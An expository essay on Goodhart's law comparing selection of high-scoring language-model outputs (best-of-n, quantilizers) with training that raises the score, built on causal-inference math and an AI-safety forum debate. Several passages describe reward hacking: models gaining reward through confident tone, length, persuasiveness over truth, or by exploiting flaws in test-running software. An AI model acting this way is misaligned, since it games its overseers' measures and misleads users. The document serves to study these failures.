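# Filtering for a High Proxy Score Versus Intervening to Raise It

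## Seeing a high score and causing one

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure when they make a choice. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and lenders use credit scores in place of a borrower's future conduct. Developers of language models use the score from a reward model, a second model trained on people's preference judgements, in place of whatever makes an answer good. Below, U is the proxy and V is the goal.

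In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) narrows it to cases where optimisation itself destroys the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. The formal theory is still unsettled, and *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) names causality as one of the theory's central questions.

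There are two ways to get high-scoring outputs from a model, filtering and intervening. Filtering means drawing samples from the model's base distribution and keeping those that score well, without changing the model. The base distribution is the probability of each possible output before any selection or further training. The best-known form of filtering, best-of-n, keeps the highest scorer out of n samples. Intervening means changing the model's weights, its internal state or the finished output to raise the score.

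Either way, the user ends up with a high U. Some AI safety researchers argue that the filtered output is more likely to also have a high V, because filtering only selects outputs by their scores, while training changes the scores. They take this distinction from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions.

### Observing a value and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, explains the distinction with a barometer. One person reports observing a reading of x, and another reports setting the reading to x. Ordinary conditional probability treats both reports as the event "the reading is x", so it wrongly gives the same chance of a storm in both cases. Pearl therefore uses a separate operator, do(X = x), for deliberately setting a variable.

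For a proxy U and a goal V, E[V | U = u] is the average value of V among the cases whose score happens to be u. E[V | do(U = u)] is the average value V would take if somebody forced the score to u in every case. If a filter keeps every case that scores above a threshold, the average value of V among those cases is a weighted average of E[V | U = u] over the scores that pass.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines the do-operator on a set of structural equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random disturbance. To carry out do(U = u), one replaces the equation for U with the constant u and leaves every other equation unchanged. The average of V in the altered system is E[V | do(U = u)]. Variables upstream of U are unaffected, since only U's equation has changed.

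Let U be the score and X its direct causes. Conditioning on a score u divides the joint probability of everything in the system by P(u), the overall probability of that score. Intervening to set the score divides it by P(u | x), the probability of the score given its causes. Conditioning therefore shifts probability towards causes that make the score likely, while intervening leaves the probabilities of the causes unchanged. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that there is probably no rain, while someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season.

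### Height and basketball

The gap between the two averages depends on the direction of causation between U and V. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all variables are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that U and V have a correlation of 0.5.

| Causal diagram | Proxy U | Goal V | Average V where U is observed at u | Average V after setting U to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
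| U → V | height | basketball ability | 0.5u | 0.5u |
| V → U | basketball ability | height | 0.5u | 0 |
| U ← X → V | shoe size | basketball ability (X is height) | 0.5u | 0 |

A scout wants able players but can measure only height. Height directly helps a player, so the causal arrow runs from proxy to goal. If the scout recruits people who are two standard deviations taller than average, their ability will average one standard deviation above the mean. If a treatment instead made randomly chosen people that tall and changed nothing else about them, their average ability would rise by the same amount, because the treatment overrides the equation for height but leaves the equation for ability intact. The relationship need not be linear or the variables normally distributed. Pearl shows that the two averages agree for any equation linking height (U) to ability (V), provided the disturbance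 in V is independent of everything that determines U.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a person who wants to be taller, notices that height is correlated with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Here the goal is height and the proxy is skill. Choosing people from a list of skilled players yields tall people, but coaching someone improves their skill without making them taller, because height is a cause of skill and not an effect of it.

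A proxy and the outcome it predicts can share a cause. If the scout had only a list of shoe sizes, it would be sensible to shortlist the players with the largest shoes, because tall people have large feet and play better. But giving players larger shoes would not improve their game.

Pearl gives a general condition under which setting U to a value and observing that value lead to the same prediction about V: once the value of U is known, the direct causes of U must give no further information about V. The case of the scout who measures height meets this condition, as long as nothing that makes people tall also affects their play other than through height. The case of the person who takes up basketball fails it because the goal directly causes the proxy.

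All three rows of the table have the same joint distribution of U and V, so the column for observed scores is the same in each. Filtering therefore gives the same result whichever way the arrows run, and a large part of its appeal is that it can be done without knowing their direction. Intervening does require that knowledge, which no amount of data on scores and outcomes from the undisturbed system can provide.

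Real cases usually combine the diagrams. Good childhood nutrition might increase both height and stamina, and height would still help directly. In Pearl's standardised linear model, the correlation then equals β + c, where β is the direct effect of U on V and c is the covariance between the background factors behind each. The expected value of the goal is (β + c)u when we observe a score of u, but βu when we set the score to u. The difference, cu, is the advantage of filtering over intervening, and it can be positive or negative. If the most common cause of extreme height were a disorder that impairs movement, c would be negative, and making healthy people tall would produce better players than recruiting people who are already tall. The do-operator is therefore not enough to rank filtering above intervention without a further premise about the background factors.

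A language model's score fits none of the rows exactly. The reward model computes the score, U, from the text, and the text also determines the answer's usefulness, V, so the text is a shared cause of both. Developers change which texts the model produces rather than overwriting the score directly. Such a change can raise both U and V, or U alone, depending on which features of the text it alters. Garrabrant's wording allows for this, because he describes the failure as raising U through some mechanism that does not involve V.

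### Four kinds of failure

Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, and causation is only one of them. He later defined the four more formally in a paper with David Manheim.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If U equals V plus an independent error, a case with a very high U probably has a high V and probably also a positive error, so V will predictably be lower than the score suggests. Garrabrant's example is that the best basketball player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his or her twenties would probably play worse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also mild, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that there is no Goodhart effect when the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, since optimising the proxy more keeps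 improving the goal on average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposes dropping the category, because height predicts ability at least as well among the very tall as it did before anyone selected on it.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so basketball would have been a struggle. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two routes to this failure:

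- In what they call model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplified fit, adequate over the range where people collected the data and increasingly wrong outside it. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve behaves this way.
- In a change of regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed its makers designed it for, so that the link between the reading and the damage changes there.

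Causal failure occurs when a proxy U correlates with a goal V without causing it, and someone raises U in a way that leaves V unchanged. An example is a person who practises basketball in order to grow, because basketball players tend to be tall. The clearest case is a teacher who alters the grades in the register, which raises the grades without anyone learning anything.

Adversarial failure requires a second agent with a different aim. Once a selector announces a proxy, that agent has a reason to make whatever serves its own aim score highly. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out that this category fits awkwardly with the others because it is defined in terms of agents, while they are defined in terms of statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant in effect accept the overlap, since in their account the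 adversary does damage through the other mechanisms, such as by exploiting noise or tampering with a cause.

Garrabrant offers a test for telling causal failure from the other kinds, which is to sample from the worlds that occur anyway and take one where the proxy U is high, rather than intervening to raise U. If the problem disappears, it was causal. For example, recruiting from a basketball team is a way to find tall people, even though joining the team makes no one taller. Garrabrant's more practical example is choosing among several algorithms by their performance on test inputs. Choosing an algorithm does not change how well it works, so no causal failure can arise, though the winner may still have scored highest by luck.

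When he wrote the post, he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure. He thought that most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid it. The case for filtering language model outputs holds only if he was wrong about that.

The test also removes only the failure that an action causes, and leaves in place whatever misunderstanding of the causes led to that action. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the same mistakes produce regressional or extremal failure when a person selects instead of intervening, and *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* makes the same point. Suppose the scout with the list of shoe sizes believes that large feet themselves help a player, and runs a second round of selection among candidates who are all exactly 6′6″. With height fixed, shoe size carries no information about ability,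 so the second round is worthless even though the scout filtered correctly and did not intervene.

### The argument about language models

In December 2022 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, published a post on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this procedure people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the language model to score highly. Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, wrote that RLHF did not seem worse to him than other ways of making a model helpful, such as generating 100 outputs and having a different model pick the best. He added that many people disagreed and that he had heard no compelling argument from them. The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, replied in the comments with an argument in four steps:

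1. Human feedback is wrong in systematic ways. Raters approve of a confabulation that looks well reasoned much more readily than of "I don't know".
2. A model trained to predict internet text retains some of the correlations in that text between the features raters go by, such as the look of careful reasoning, and the features they care about, such as internal coherence and agreement with other information.
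3. Reinforcement learning applies pressure to break these correlations in favour of the features raters go by.
4. Filtering the finished outputs optimises for the same features and leaves the correlations intact, so an output that passes is more likely to have what the raters thought they were selecting for.

In the notation above, step 2 is the claim that E[V | U = u] rises with u in the base distribution. In step 4, someone gets that benefit by observing scores, while in step 3, someone loses it by setting them. Shlegeris accepted steps 1 and 2 but was unsure about 3 and 4. Most of the discussion that followed was about what training does to the correlations and how hard one has to filter to match training.

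Step 1 applies to filtering too, so it deserves more suspicion than it received. Suppose a user asks a question the model doesn't know the answer to. Of a hundred samples, ninety may be fluent inventions and ten may be admissions of ignorance, and a filter built on the raters' preferences will discard the admissions. For that question, the proxy and the goal were opposed from the start, without any intervention to break a correlation between them. Step 4 is therefore a claim about averages over many questions, and its strength depends on how well the useful correlation from step 2 holds in the kind of text at hand.

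In the same thread, Dalrymple called causal failure a huge problem for RLHF and said that equally powerful filtering does not have it. He expected regressional error with either method, but thought it might be manageable where the training text came from people. He was not very optimistic about filtering as a method of alignment, and limited the comparison to near-term help with alignment research. *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* makes the broader claim that conditioning is preferable to RLHF for current language models in general. However, it uses "conditioning" to mean training a model on text with the ratings placed in front and then prompting it with a high rating, not sampling outputs and discarding those with low scores.

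Filtering for a high proxy score rules out causal failure but not extremal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant state that regressional and extremal failure both require selection pressure and that neither involves an intervention. The argument is easily oversimplified into the claim that filtering brings only regressional error. If that were true, harder selection would never be counterproductive with ordinary noise, but neither of the texts that these terms come from supports the claim.

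Garrabrant gives an example in which selecting for a high score eventually lowers the true value, although nobody intervenes and the distribution never changes. The score U and the value V are normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, restricted to points inside a circle of radius 5 around the origin. The filter draws n points and keeps the one with the highest U. Among points with a U of 3, the average V is about 2.4, much as it would be without the circle. At a U of 4.8, the correlation alone would predict a V of 3.84, but no permitted point has a V above 1.4. The highest possible U, 5, occurs only where V is exactly 0. As n grows, the selected point's U keeps rising, while its V rises at first and then falls. With a circle this wide, V starts to fall only after a very large number of draws, so the example proves that filtering can fail in this way but doesn't show whether a filter of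 ordinary strength ever would.

Dalrymple replied that extremal failure requires a boundary on what is possible that rules out having the highest U and the highest V together, as the circle does. For answers that people judge, he expected the region of possible answers to look more like a rectangle, where some answers win the highest approval and are also as useful as possible, even though others win the same approval and are useless. He allowed for an exception when people cannot be convinced of some truth, but thought the resulting losses were small enough to accept.

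That is an empirical conjecture about answers and raters, and it covers only part of what Garrabrant meant, because his definition of extremal failure does not require a boundary. Very high scores are rare in the base distribution, so V can be low at those scores without weakening the overall correlation. In a rectangle, the top edge holds answers of every quality, and a filter that reaches it returns the ones the base model produces most often. The correlation in step 2 comes almost entirely from ordinary outputs, so it gives little evidence about which answers the filter will return.

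## What filtering changes and what it leaves alone

A filter returns only text that the base model has written, so we can calculate how much the filtered outputs differ from ordinary ones and how much of a high proxy score U carries over to the goal V.

Let π(y) be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt with the text y. A threshold filter draws answers from the base model until one scores at or above a cut-off, and returns that answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a fraction q of the base model's answers would pass, the filter returns each passing answer with probability π(y)/q and every other answer with probability zero. The filter needs 1/q draws on average. If one answer in a hundred would pass, each passing answer becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the filter needs 100 draws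 on average.

Best-of-n instead draws a fixed number n of independent answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. If F(u) is the fraction of the base model's answers that score u or less, then the winner scores u or less with probability F(u)ⁿ, because all n draws must do so. When scores vary continuously, differentiating this shows that best-of-n multiplies the base density of an answer with score u by n·F(u)ⁿ⁻¹. In the simplest case, given in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026), the base model draws y uniformly between 0 and 1, higher y scores better, and the winner has density n·yⁿ⁻¹.

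The names for these procedures vary. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the term to also include fine-tuning the model on the samples that scored well. This fine-tuning is an intervention because it changes the weights.

### The goal at a given score

Both filters use only the scores, so filtering changes how often each score occurs but not the distribution of V at any given score.

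To prove this for best-of-n, let (U₁, V₁), …, (Uₙ, Vₙ) be independent draws from the base distribution, and suppose that someone reveals all n scores but none of the goal values. Because the draws are independent, the other scores give no information about V₁ beyond what U₁ gives. V₁ therefore follows the base distribution of V at the score U₁, and likewise for every other draw. The filter now chooses a winner from the scores alone, so its choice adds no information about any V. If the winner has the score u, its V still follows P(V | U = u). In symbols,

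P_filter(u, v) = P_filter(u) · P(v | u),

and only the first factor on the right differs from the base distribution. The proof for a threshold filter is shorter, since whether an answer passes depends on nothing but its score.

The same reasoning applies to the whole text of an answer, so the filter doesn't change the relative frequencies of answers with equal scores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives its bounds by assuming that a link of this kind between score and text is the same before and after selection. This is guaranteed if the answers are drawn independently and the filter chooses by score alone, breaking any ties at random. If the filter broke ties by picking the longer answer, it would be using information other than U, and the result would no longer hold.

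Beirami and colleagues use a toy model with three outputs that have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, in order of increasing score. Suppose each output stands for a group of answers with the same score, and that 20%, 50% and 80% of the answers in the three groups are correct.

| Score | Correct at this score | Share in base distribution | Share under best-of-2 | Share under best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
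| Low | 20% | 30% | 9% | under 0.001% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 72% | 34.9% |
| High | 80% | 10% | 19% | 65.1% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | 44% | 53% | 69.5% |

Accuracy improves because the filter returns more answers from the high-scoring group. No filter that uses only this score can exceed 80% accuracy, however many samples it draws, because a fifth of the answers in the top group are wrong and the score does not distinguish them from the correct ones.

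The result holds for each prompt separately but can fail for data pooled over many prompts. Suppose answers to easy questions usually score around 2 and are nearly all correct, while answers to hard questions usually score around 0, rarely reach 2, and are often wrong even then. In unfiltered data, almost every answer scoring 2 is to an easy question, so a score of 2 looks like a reliable sign of a correct answer. Best-of-1000 returns one answer to every question, and even for hard questions it finds answers that score 2 or more. Hard questions now make up a larger share of the answers scoring 2, so accuracy at that score falls across the pool, although it stays the same for each question. A developer who estimated accuracy from the unfiltered pool would overestimate how accurate the filtered answers are. Discarding low-scoring answers from the whole pool, so that some questions get no answer,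 would avoid this problem.

Because a filter does not alter the answers it chooses among, a developer can measure its effect in advance. OpenAI does this by drawing N answers, ranking them by U from 1 (worst) to N (best) and measuring V for each. The answer ranked i has the highest U in a random subset of n of these answers with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The sum of the V values, each weighted by this probability, estimates the average V under best-of-n, and the same N answers can be used for every n up to N. The method needs true values of V, at least on a test set. It also cannot estimate the average for n larger than N, where the filter would reach scores not yet sampled.

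### How much more likely an output can become

The density ratio is an output's new probability divided by its base probability. For a threshold filter that keeps the top fraction q, the ratio is 1/q for every output that passes and 0 for the rest.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, an AI safety institute, proposed a filter for choosing actions called the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions. She was concerned about agents that maximise an incomplete objective, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. This holds even when a single common action straddles the cut-off, because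 the quantilizer counts only as much of that action's probability as is needed to reach q.

Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n. An output with base probability ε can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε. If the base model produces some text once in a billion answers, best-of-1000 returns it at most once in a million. Best-of-n never returns text that has zero probability under the base model.

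With continuous scores, best-of-1000 sampling makes an output at most 1,000 times as likely, and only the very highest scorers come close to that limit. An output that just reaches the top 0.1% becomes 368 times as likely, and every output outside the top 0.7% becomes less likely than before. The increase depends only on how the output's score ranks, so it is the same whether a top score is deserved or results from an error in the reward model.

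The limits on probability also limit average harm. Suppose the proxy omits some harm that is never negative and averages k in the base distribution. After filtering, that harm averages at most k/q for a threshold filter and nk for best-of-n. If the base model makes a serious error in one of every 10,000 answers, best-of-1000 makes one in at most a tenth of its answers, which is a weak guarantee. Carey's guarantee for quantilizers has the same form, and it requires an upper limit on how much good the proxy can omit. Without that limit, the base average might be tolerable only because great benefits offset great harms, and a filter could keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey shows that if the omitted part is unlimited in both directions, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

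The most common summary of how far a filter has moved from the base model is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new outputs. For a threshold filter it is log(1/q), since the ratio is the same for everything that passes. For best-of-n with continuous scores, let s be the fraction of the base model's answers that score below the winner. Both the density of s and the density ratio are n·sⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log s under that density is −1/n. Therefore

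KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1000, best-of-n has a divergence of 5.91 nats (natural-log units), compared with 6.91 for a filter that keeps the top thousandth. Both take the same number of draws on average, but best-of-n changes the distribution slightly less and reaches a slightly lower score.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treated as always exact, is only an upper bound when the model has a finite set of possible outputs. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output nearly every time, so the true divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value increases without limit. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact if every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

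The formula's error is usually negligible for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the formula overstates the divergence of best-of-1000 by at most 0.002 nats. The error can be larger for short factual questions. When Beirami and colleagues asked a Gemma model questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at an n of about 20, because the model kept giving the same answers. Studies that use the formula to compare filtering with training can therefore overstate how far filtering has moved the outputs, and so understate its gain for a given divergence.

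### How much of the score carries over

To predict V after filtering, one also needs to know how V depends on U. Suppose the two are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of ρ. Let R = V − ρU be the part of V that the score doesn't predict. The covariance of R with U is ρ − ρ = 0, and for jointly normal variables a covariance of zero implies independence. R therefore averages zero at every score, which gives

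E[V | U = u] = ρu.

A filter that uses only U preserves this relationship, so the average V after filtering is ρ times the average U. With 1,000 draws, the highest U is 3.24 on average. If ρ is 0.6, that draw's V averages 0.6 × 3.24, or about 1.94. Raising a random output's U to 3.24 without affecting V would leave the average V at 0.

The difference between 3.24 and 1.94 is the regressional error. Choosing by V itself would have given an average of 1.94 with only about 24 draws.

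The size of the shortfall depends on the units. Suppose U is V plus independent noise, both in the units of V. A correlation of 0.6 then means the noise has 1.78 times the variance of V, and the winner's raw score averages 5.40, of which 1.94 is V and 3.46 is noise. The winner's average advantage in V is 60% of its apparent advantage when each is measured in its own standard deviations, but only 36%, the square of the correlation, in raw points.

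| n | Winner's average U | Winner's average V (ρ = 0.6) | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 8.21 |

More selection always helps in this model, because V is on average a fixed positive multiple of U, and the winner's average U keeps rising with n. The average gap between U and V also widens, from 0.62 at n = 10 to 1.54 at n = 10,000, so the score overstates the winner's value by more even as the winner improves. A user who knows the correlation can correct for this by multiplying the score by 0.6.

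Selection can help even if the scores and errors aren't normal. Increasing n lowers F(u)ⁿ wherever F(u) is between 0 and 1, so the winner becomes more likely to exceed any such score. If E[V | U = u] never falls as u rises, the winner's average V cannot fall either. The effect of filtering therefore depends on the shape of that curve at the scores the filter reaches. A boundary on the possible outputs, as in Garrabrant's circle, can make the curve fall there. Heavy-tailed errors, which are large far more often than normal errors, can also make the top scores unreliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that with such errors some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward but no more utility than the base model.

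The curve does turn down in practice. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied best-of-n to a small Llama model on grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% by n = 512. Filtering cannot change how accurate the answers at a given score are, so for some of the problems, the base model's highest-scoring answers must already have been wrong more often than answers with somewhat lower scores.

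### What a high score costs

If scores are normally distributed, the average number of draws needed to get a score at least g standard deviations above the mean is one divided by the probability that a single draw scores that high. For large g, that probability is close to exp(−g²/2)/(g√(2π)), so the number of draws is roughly g√(2π)·exp(g²/2), and most of its growth soon comes from the exponential factor. Getting a score at least 3 standard deviations above the mean takes about 740 draws on average, 4 takes about 32,000, 5 takes about 3.5 million, and 6 takes about a billion.

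Improving V by filtering takes even more draws than improving the score by the same amount. An average V of v requires a score of about v/ρ, so the number of draws grows roughly as exp(v²/(2ρ²)). At a correlation of 0.6, an average V of 3 requires a score of 5, which takes about 3.5 million draws. A filter that could measure V directly would find an output with a V of 3 or more in about 740 draws. Because the growth is exponential, a reward model with a modestly higher correlation can need far fewer draws. At a correlation of 0.75, a score of 4 is enough, which takes about 32,000 draws.

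Mroueh derives a limit that implies the same growth rate. If the base scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). A gain of g standard deviations thus requires a divergence of at least g²/2 nats. Since the divergence of best-of-n is never more than log n, n must be at least exp(g²/2). Best-of-1000 has a divergence of 5.91 nats, and its gain of 3.24 standard deviations is close to the limit of 3.44 for that divergence.

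The limit applies to training as well, but a trained model doesn't have to draw a fresh batch of samples for every answer. With best-of-n, each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline, and estimates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples for each prompt.

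*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) stopped at 12,500 samples per prompt, about 8.4 nats, because of the computation required. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors, even with a model of only 1.4 billion parameters. OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for a small amount of optimisation. Its web-browsing question answerer, WebGPT, used n = 64, or 3.2 nats, which makes no answer more than 64 times as likely as it was in the base model.

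## How an intervention can raise the score without the goal

In the example with a correlation of 0.6, keeping the best of 1,000 samples gave an average U of 3.24 and an average V of 1.94. An intervention can reach the same U with almost any V, depending on what it changes.

### Three routes to the same score

Let U = Z + E and V = Z + E′, where Z, E and E′ are independent normal variables with mean 0. Z has a variance of 0.6, and E and E′ each have a variance of 0.4, so U and V have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, as before. In a language model's answer, Z might be accuracy, which raises both the reward model's score and the answer's value to the user. E might be a confident tone, which raises only the score, and E′ might be a quality that matters to the user but doesn't affect the score.

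Among outputs with a score of u, Z averages 0.6u and E averages 0.4u, in proportion to their variances. Filtering to an average score of 3.24 therefore gives outputs with an average Z of 1.94 and an average E of 1.30. Because E′ is unrelated to the score, it still averages 0, so V averages 1.94. An intervention can instead shift one part and leave the others unchanged.

| How U reaches 3.24 | Average Z | Average E | Average V |
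|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of 1,000 samples | 1.94 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Shift E by 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 | 0 |
| Shift Z by 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 3.24 |
| Shift E by 5.24 and Z by −2 | −2 | 5.24 | −2 |

If a fraction w of the increase in U comes through Z, and E′ doesn't change, V averages 3.24w. For filtering, w is 0.6, so an intervention gives a higher average V than filtering only if more than 60% of the increase comes through Z. If the correlation were 0.9, more than 90% would have to come through Z. A more accurate proxy therefore makes it harder for an intervention to do better than filtering at a given score.

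Erik Jenner gave a two-variable version of this example in the comments under Buck Shlegeris's post. One person draws 1,000 pairs (X, Y) from a correlated normal distribution and keeps the pair with the highest X, which will probably have a high Y too. Another person changes the distribution's parameters until a typical draw has an X at the old 99.9th percentile. If they shift only the mean of X, Y doesn't improve. Jenner suggested treating a neural network's computations as a causal graph, in which training might strengthen whatever produces high ratings without strengthening whatever produces truth. He did not expect to find cleanly separate circuits for the two, and he was unsure what changes RLHF makes in practice.

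In Jenner's example, shifting E by 3.24 leaves the correlation between U and V at 0.6, because adding a constant to U doesn't affect how the two vary together. People often describe this failure as training "breaking the correlation", but that description doesn't fit this example. The average V at a given score u falls from 0.6u to 0.6(u − 3.24). A developer who checked only whether the trained model's higher-scoring outputs were still better than its lower-scoring ones would miss this. The developer would have to compare the average V before and after training.

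Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, noted in the same discussion that training can reach a high score by changing the mechanism that produces outputs, whereas filtering has to find increasingly extreme outputs of the old mechanism. He therefore expected filtering to have the worse extremal problems, if extremal and causal failure should be separated at all. The example only partly supports him. Shifting Z avoids the extreme values of E that filtering selects, which are about two standard deviations above normal. But shifting Z by 3.24 moves it 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 under filtering, and nobody has checked that accuracy and usefulness still go together that far out.

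### Where the intervention acts

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failure into three cases, according to which variable someone changes.

In a shared cause intervention, someone changes a variable that causes both the proxy and the goal. The paper's example is a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills before two correlated tests. Scores on one test will then probably predict scores on the other less well, because the training has changed one of the traits that linked them. Similarly, suppose a developer trains a language model until it gets nearly every fact right. Its answers become more useful and earn more reward, but the remaining differences in reward between answers come mostly from tone and layout.

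Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall outcome need not be worse, and in the example above it is better. The intervention instead damages any later optimisation. If the developer fixes Z at 3.24 in every output and then keeps the best of 1,000, U rises to 5.29 but V stays at 3.24. If the developer instead shifts Z by 3.24 and preserves its spread, the same filter raises U to 6.48 and V to 5.18.

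In an intermediary intervention, the goal affects the proxy through intermediate causes, and someone changes one of those causes directly. For example, a thorough answer tends to be long, and a reward model may reward length. Training a model to write longer answers then raises the score without making the answers more thorough. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar account of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without satisfying the preference behind the reward. In its diagram, features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone lie on the path from the response to the reward model's estimate, and training changes these features without affecting what people actually prefer.

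In metric manipulation, someone sets the proxy directly, like the teacher who alters grades. Manheim and Garrabrant add that if the teacher alters only some grades, they become less informative but not useless. A language model's score depends on its text, so the closest equivalent is text that exploits a flaw in the scoring software. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) sets up such a case by training coding models on the fraction of tests their programs pass. The software that runs the tests has three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem, so the experiment also measures a "gold" pass rate. A filter would accept an exploiting program too, but only if the base model happened to write one.

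Manheim and Garrabrant write that causal failure can happen without uncertainty or a misunderstanding of the relationships involved, because the action itself changes those relationships. Someone might use a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and then build so many that they slow the wind. Mateusz argues instead, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, that every failure comes from ignorance or too little computation, because someone who knew how their interventions, goal and measurements were related could in principle work out the best intervention. On this view, if an action seems to break a causal diagram, the diagram left something out, which for the windmills would be their own effect on the wind.

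The two views differ mainly over what counts as knowing the relationships. Mateusz's view is good advice for someone who chooses the intervention, such as a drug company deciding whether to target the plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, which may be only a symptom. It is less helpful in reinforcement learning, where the developer supplies a score and the algorithm finds a way to raise it without taking V into account. A developer may know that a confident tone is worthless and still get more of it if tone is the easiest way to raise the score.

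### A model that trades truth for persuasion

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, posted a model under Shlegeris's post in which training takes the worse route on its own. It imagines a language model with three submodules. A tries to write things that are true and persuasive, B tries to write things that are true but has no effect on persuasiveness, and C tries to be persuasive but has no effect on truth. They contribute amounts a, b and c, which are independent normal variables with means μA, μB and μC and variances σA², σB² and σC². The weights α, β and γ determine how much the model uses each submodule. No weight is negative, and they sum to 1. An output's truth T and persuasiveness P are

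T = αa + βb

P = αa + γc.

The developer wants truth but can measure only persuasiveness, so T is the goal and P is the proxy.

T and P have only the term αa in common, so their covariance is α²σA², while the variance of P is α²σA² + γ²σC². For jointly normal variables, the average of T at P = p is the overall average of T, plus the distance of p from the average of P times the covariance divided by the variance of P. Dividing both by α²σA² gives

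E[T | P = p] = αμA + βμB + (p − αμA − γμC) / (1 + γ²σC²/(α²σA²)).

As long as α is above zero, more persuasive outputs are truer on average, so filtering for persuasiveness also selects for truth.

Suppose the weights are 1/3 each, the variances are all 1, and the means are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Unfiltered outputs then average 0.67 on truth and 1 on persuasiveness. The denominator in the formula is 2, so outputs that score exactly 2 on persuasiveness average 0.67 + 0.5, or about 1.17, on truth. A filter that keeps every output scoring 2 or more keeps about 1 in 59. Those outputs average about 1.25 on truth, because many of them score above 2 on persuasiveness.

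Now suppose reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Average persuasiveness is α + 2γ, which is highest when γ is 1 and the other weights are 0. The trained model has an average persuasiveness of 2 with a single sample, but its truth is 0, lower than before training.

If A has a mean of 2 and C a mean of 1, training gives all the weight to A instead. The trained model then averages 2 on both persuasiveness and truth, while outputs filtered to a persuasiveness of 2 average only 1.5 on truth. Training gives all the weight to whichever of A and C is more persuasive, however small the difference, so a slight change in the submodules can turn the best result into the worst. Filtering, by contrast, relies on the correlation between truth and persuasiveness, which changes gradually as the submodules change.

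Marks also used the model to show that it takes roughly exp(μC²) samples for filtering to match the trained model's persuasiveness. With the original weights and variances, and with A and B still at a mean of 1, the number rises from 59 when μC is 2 to about 4,900 when it is 3 and 2.7 million when it is 4.

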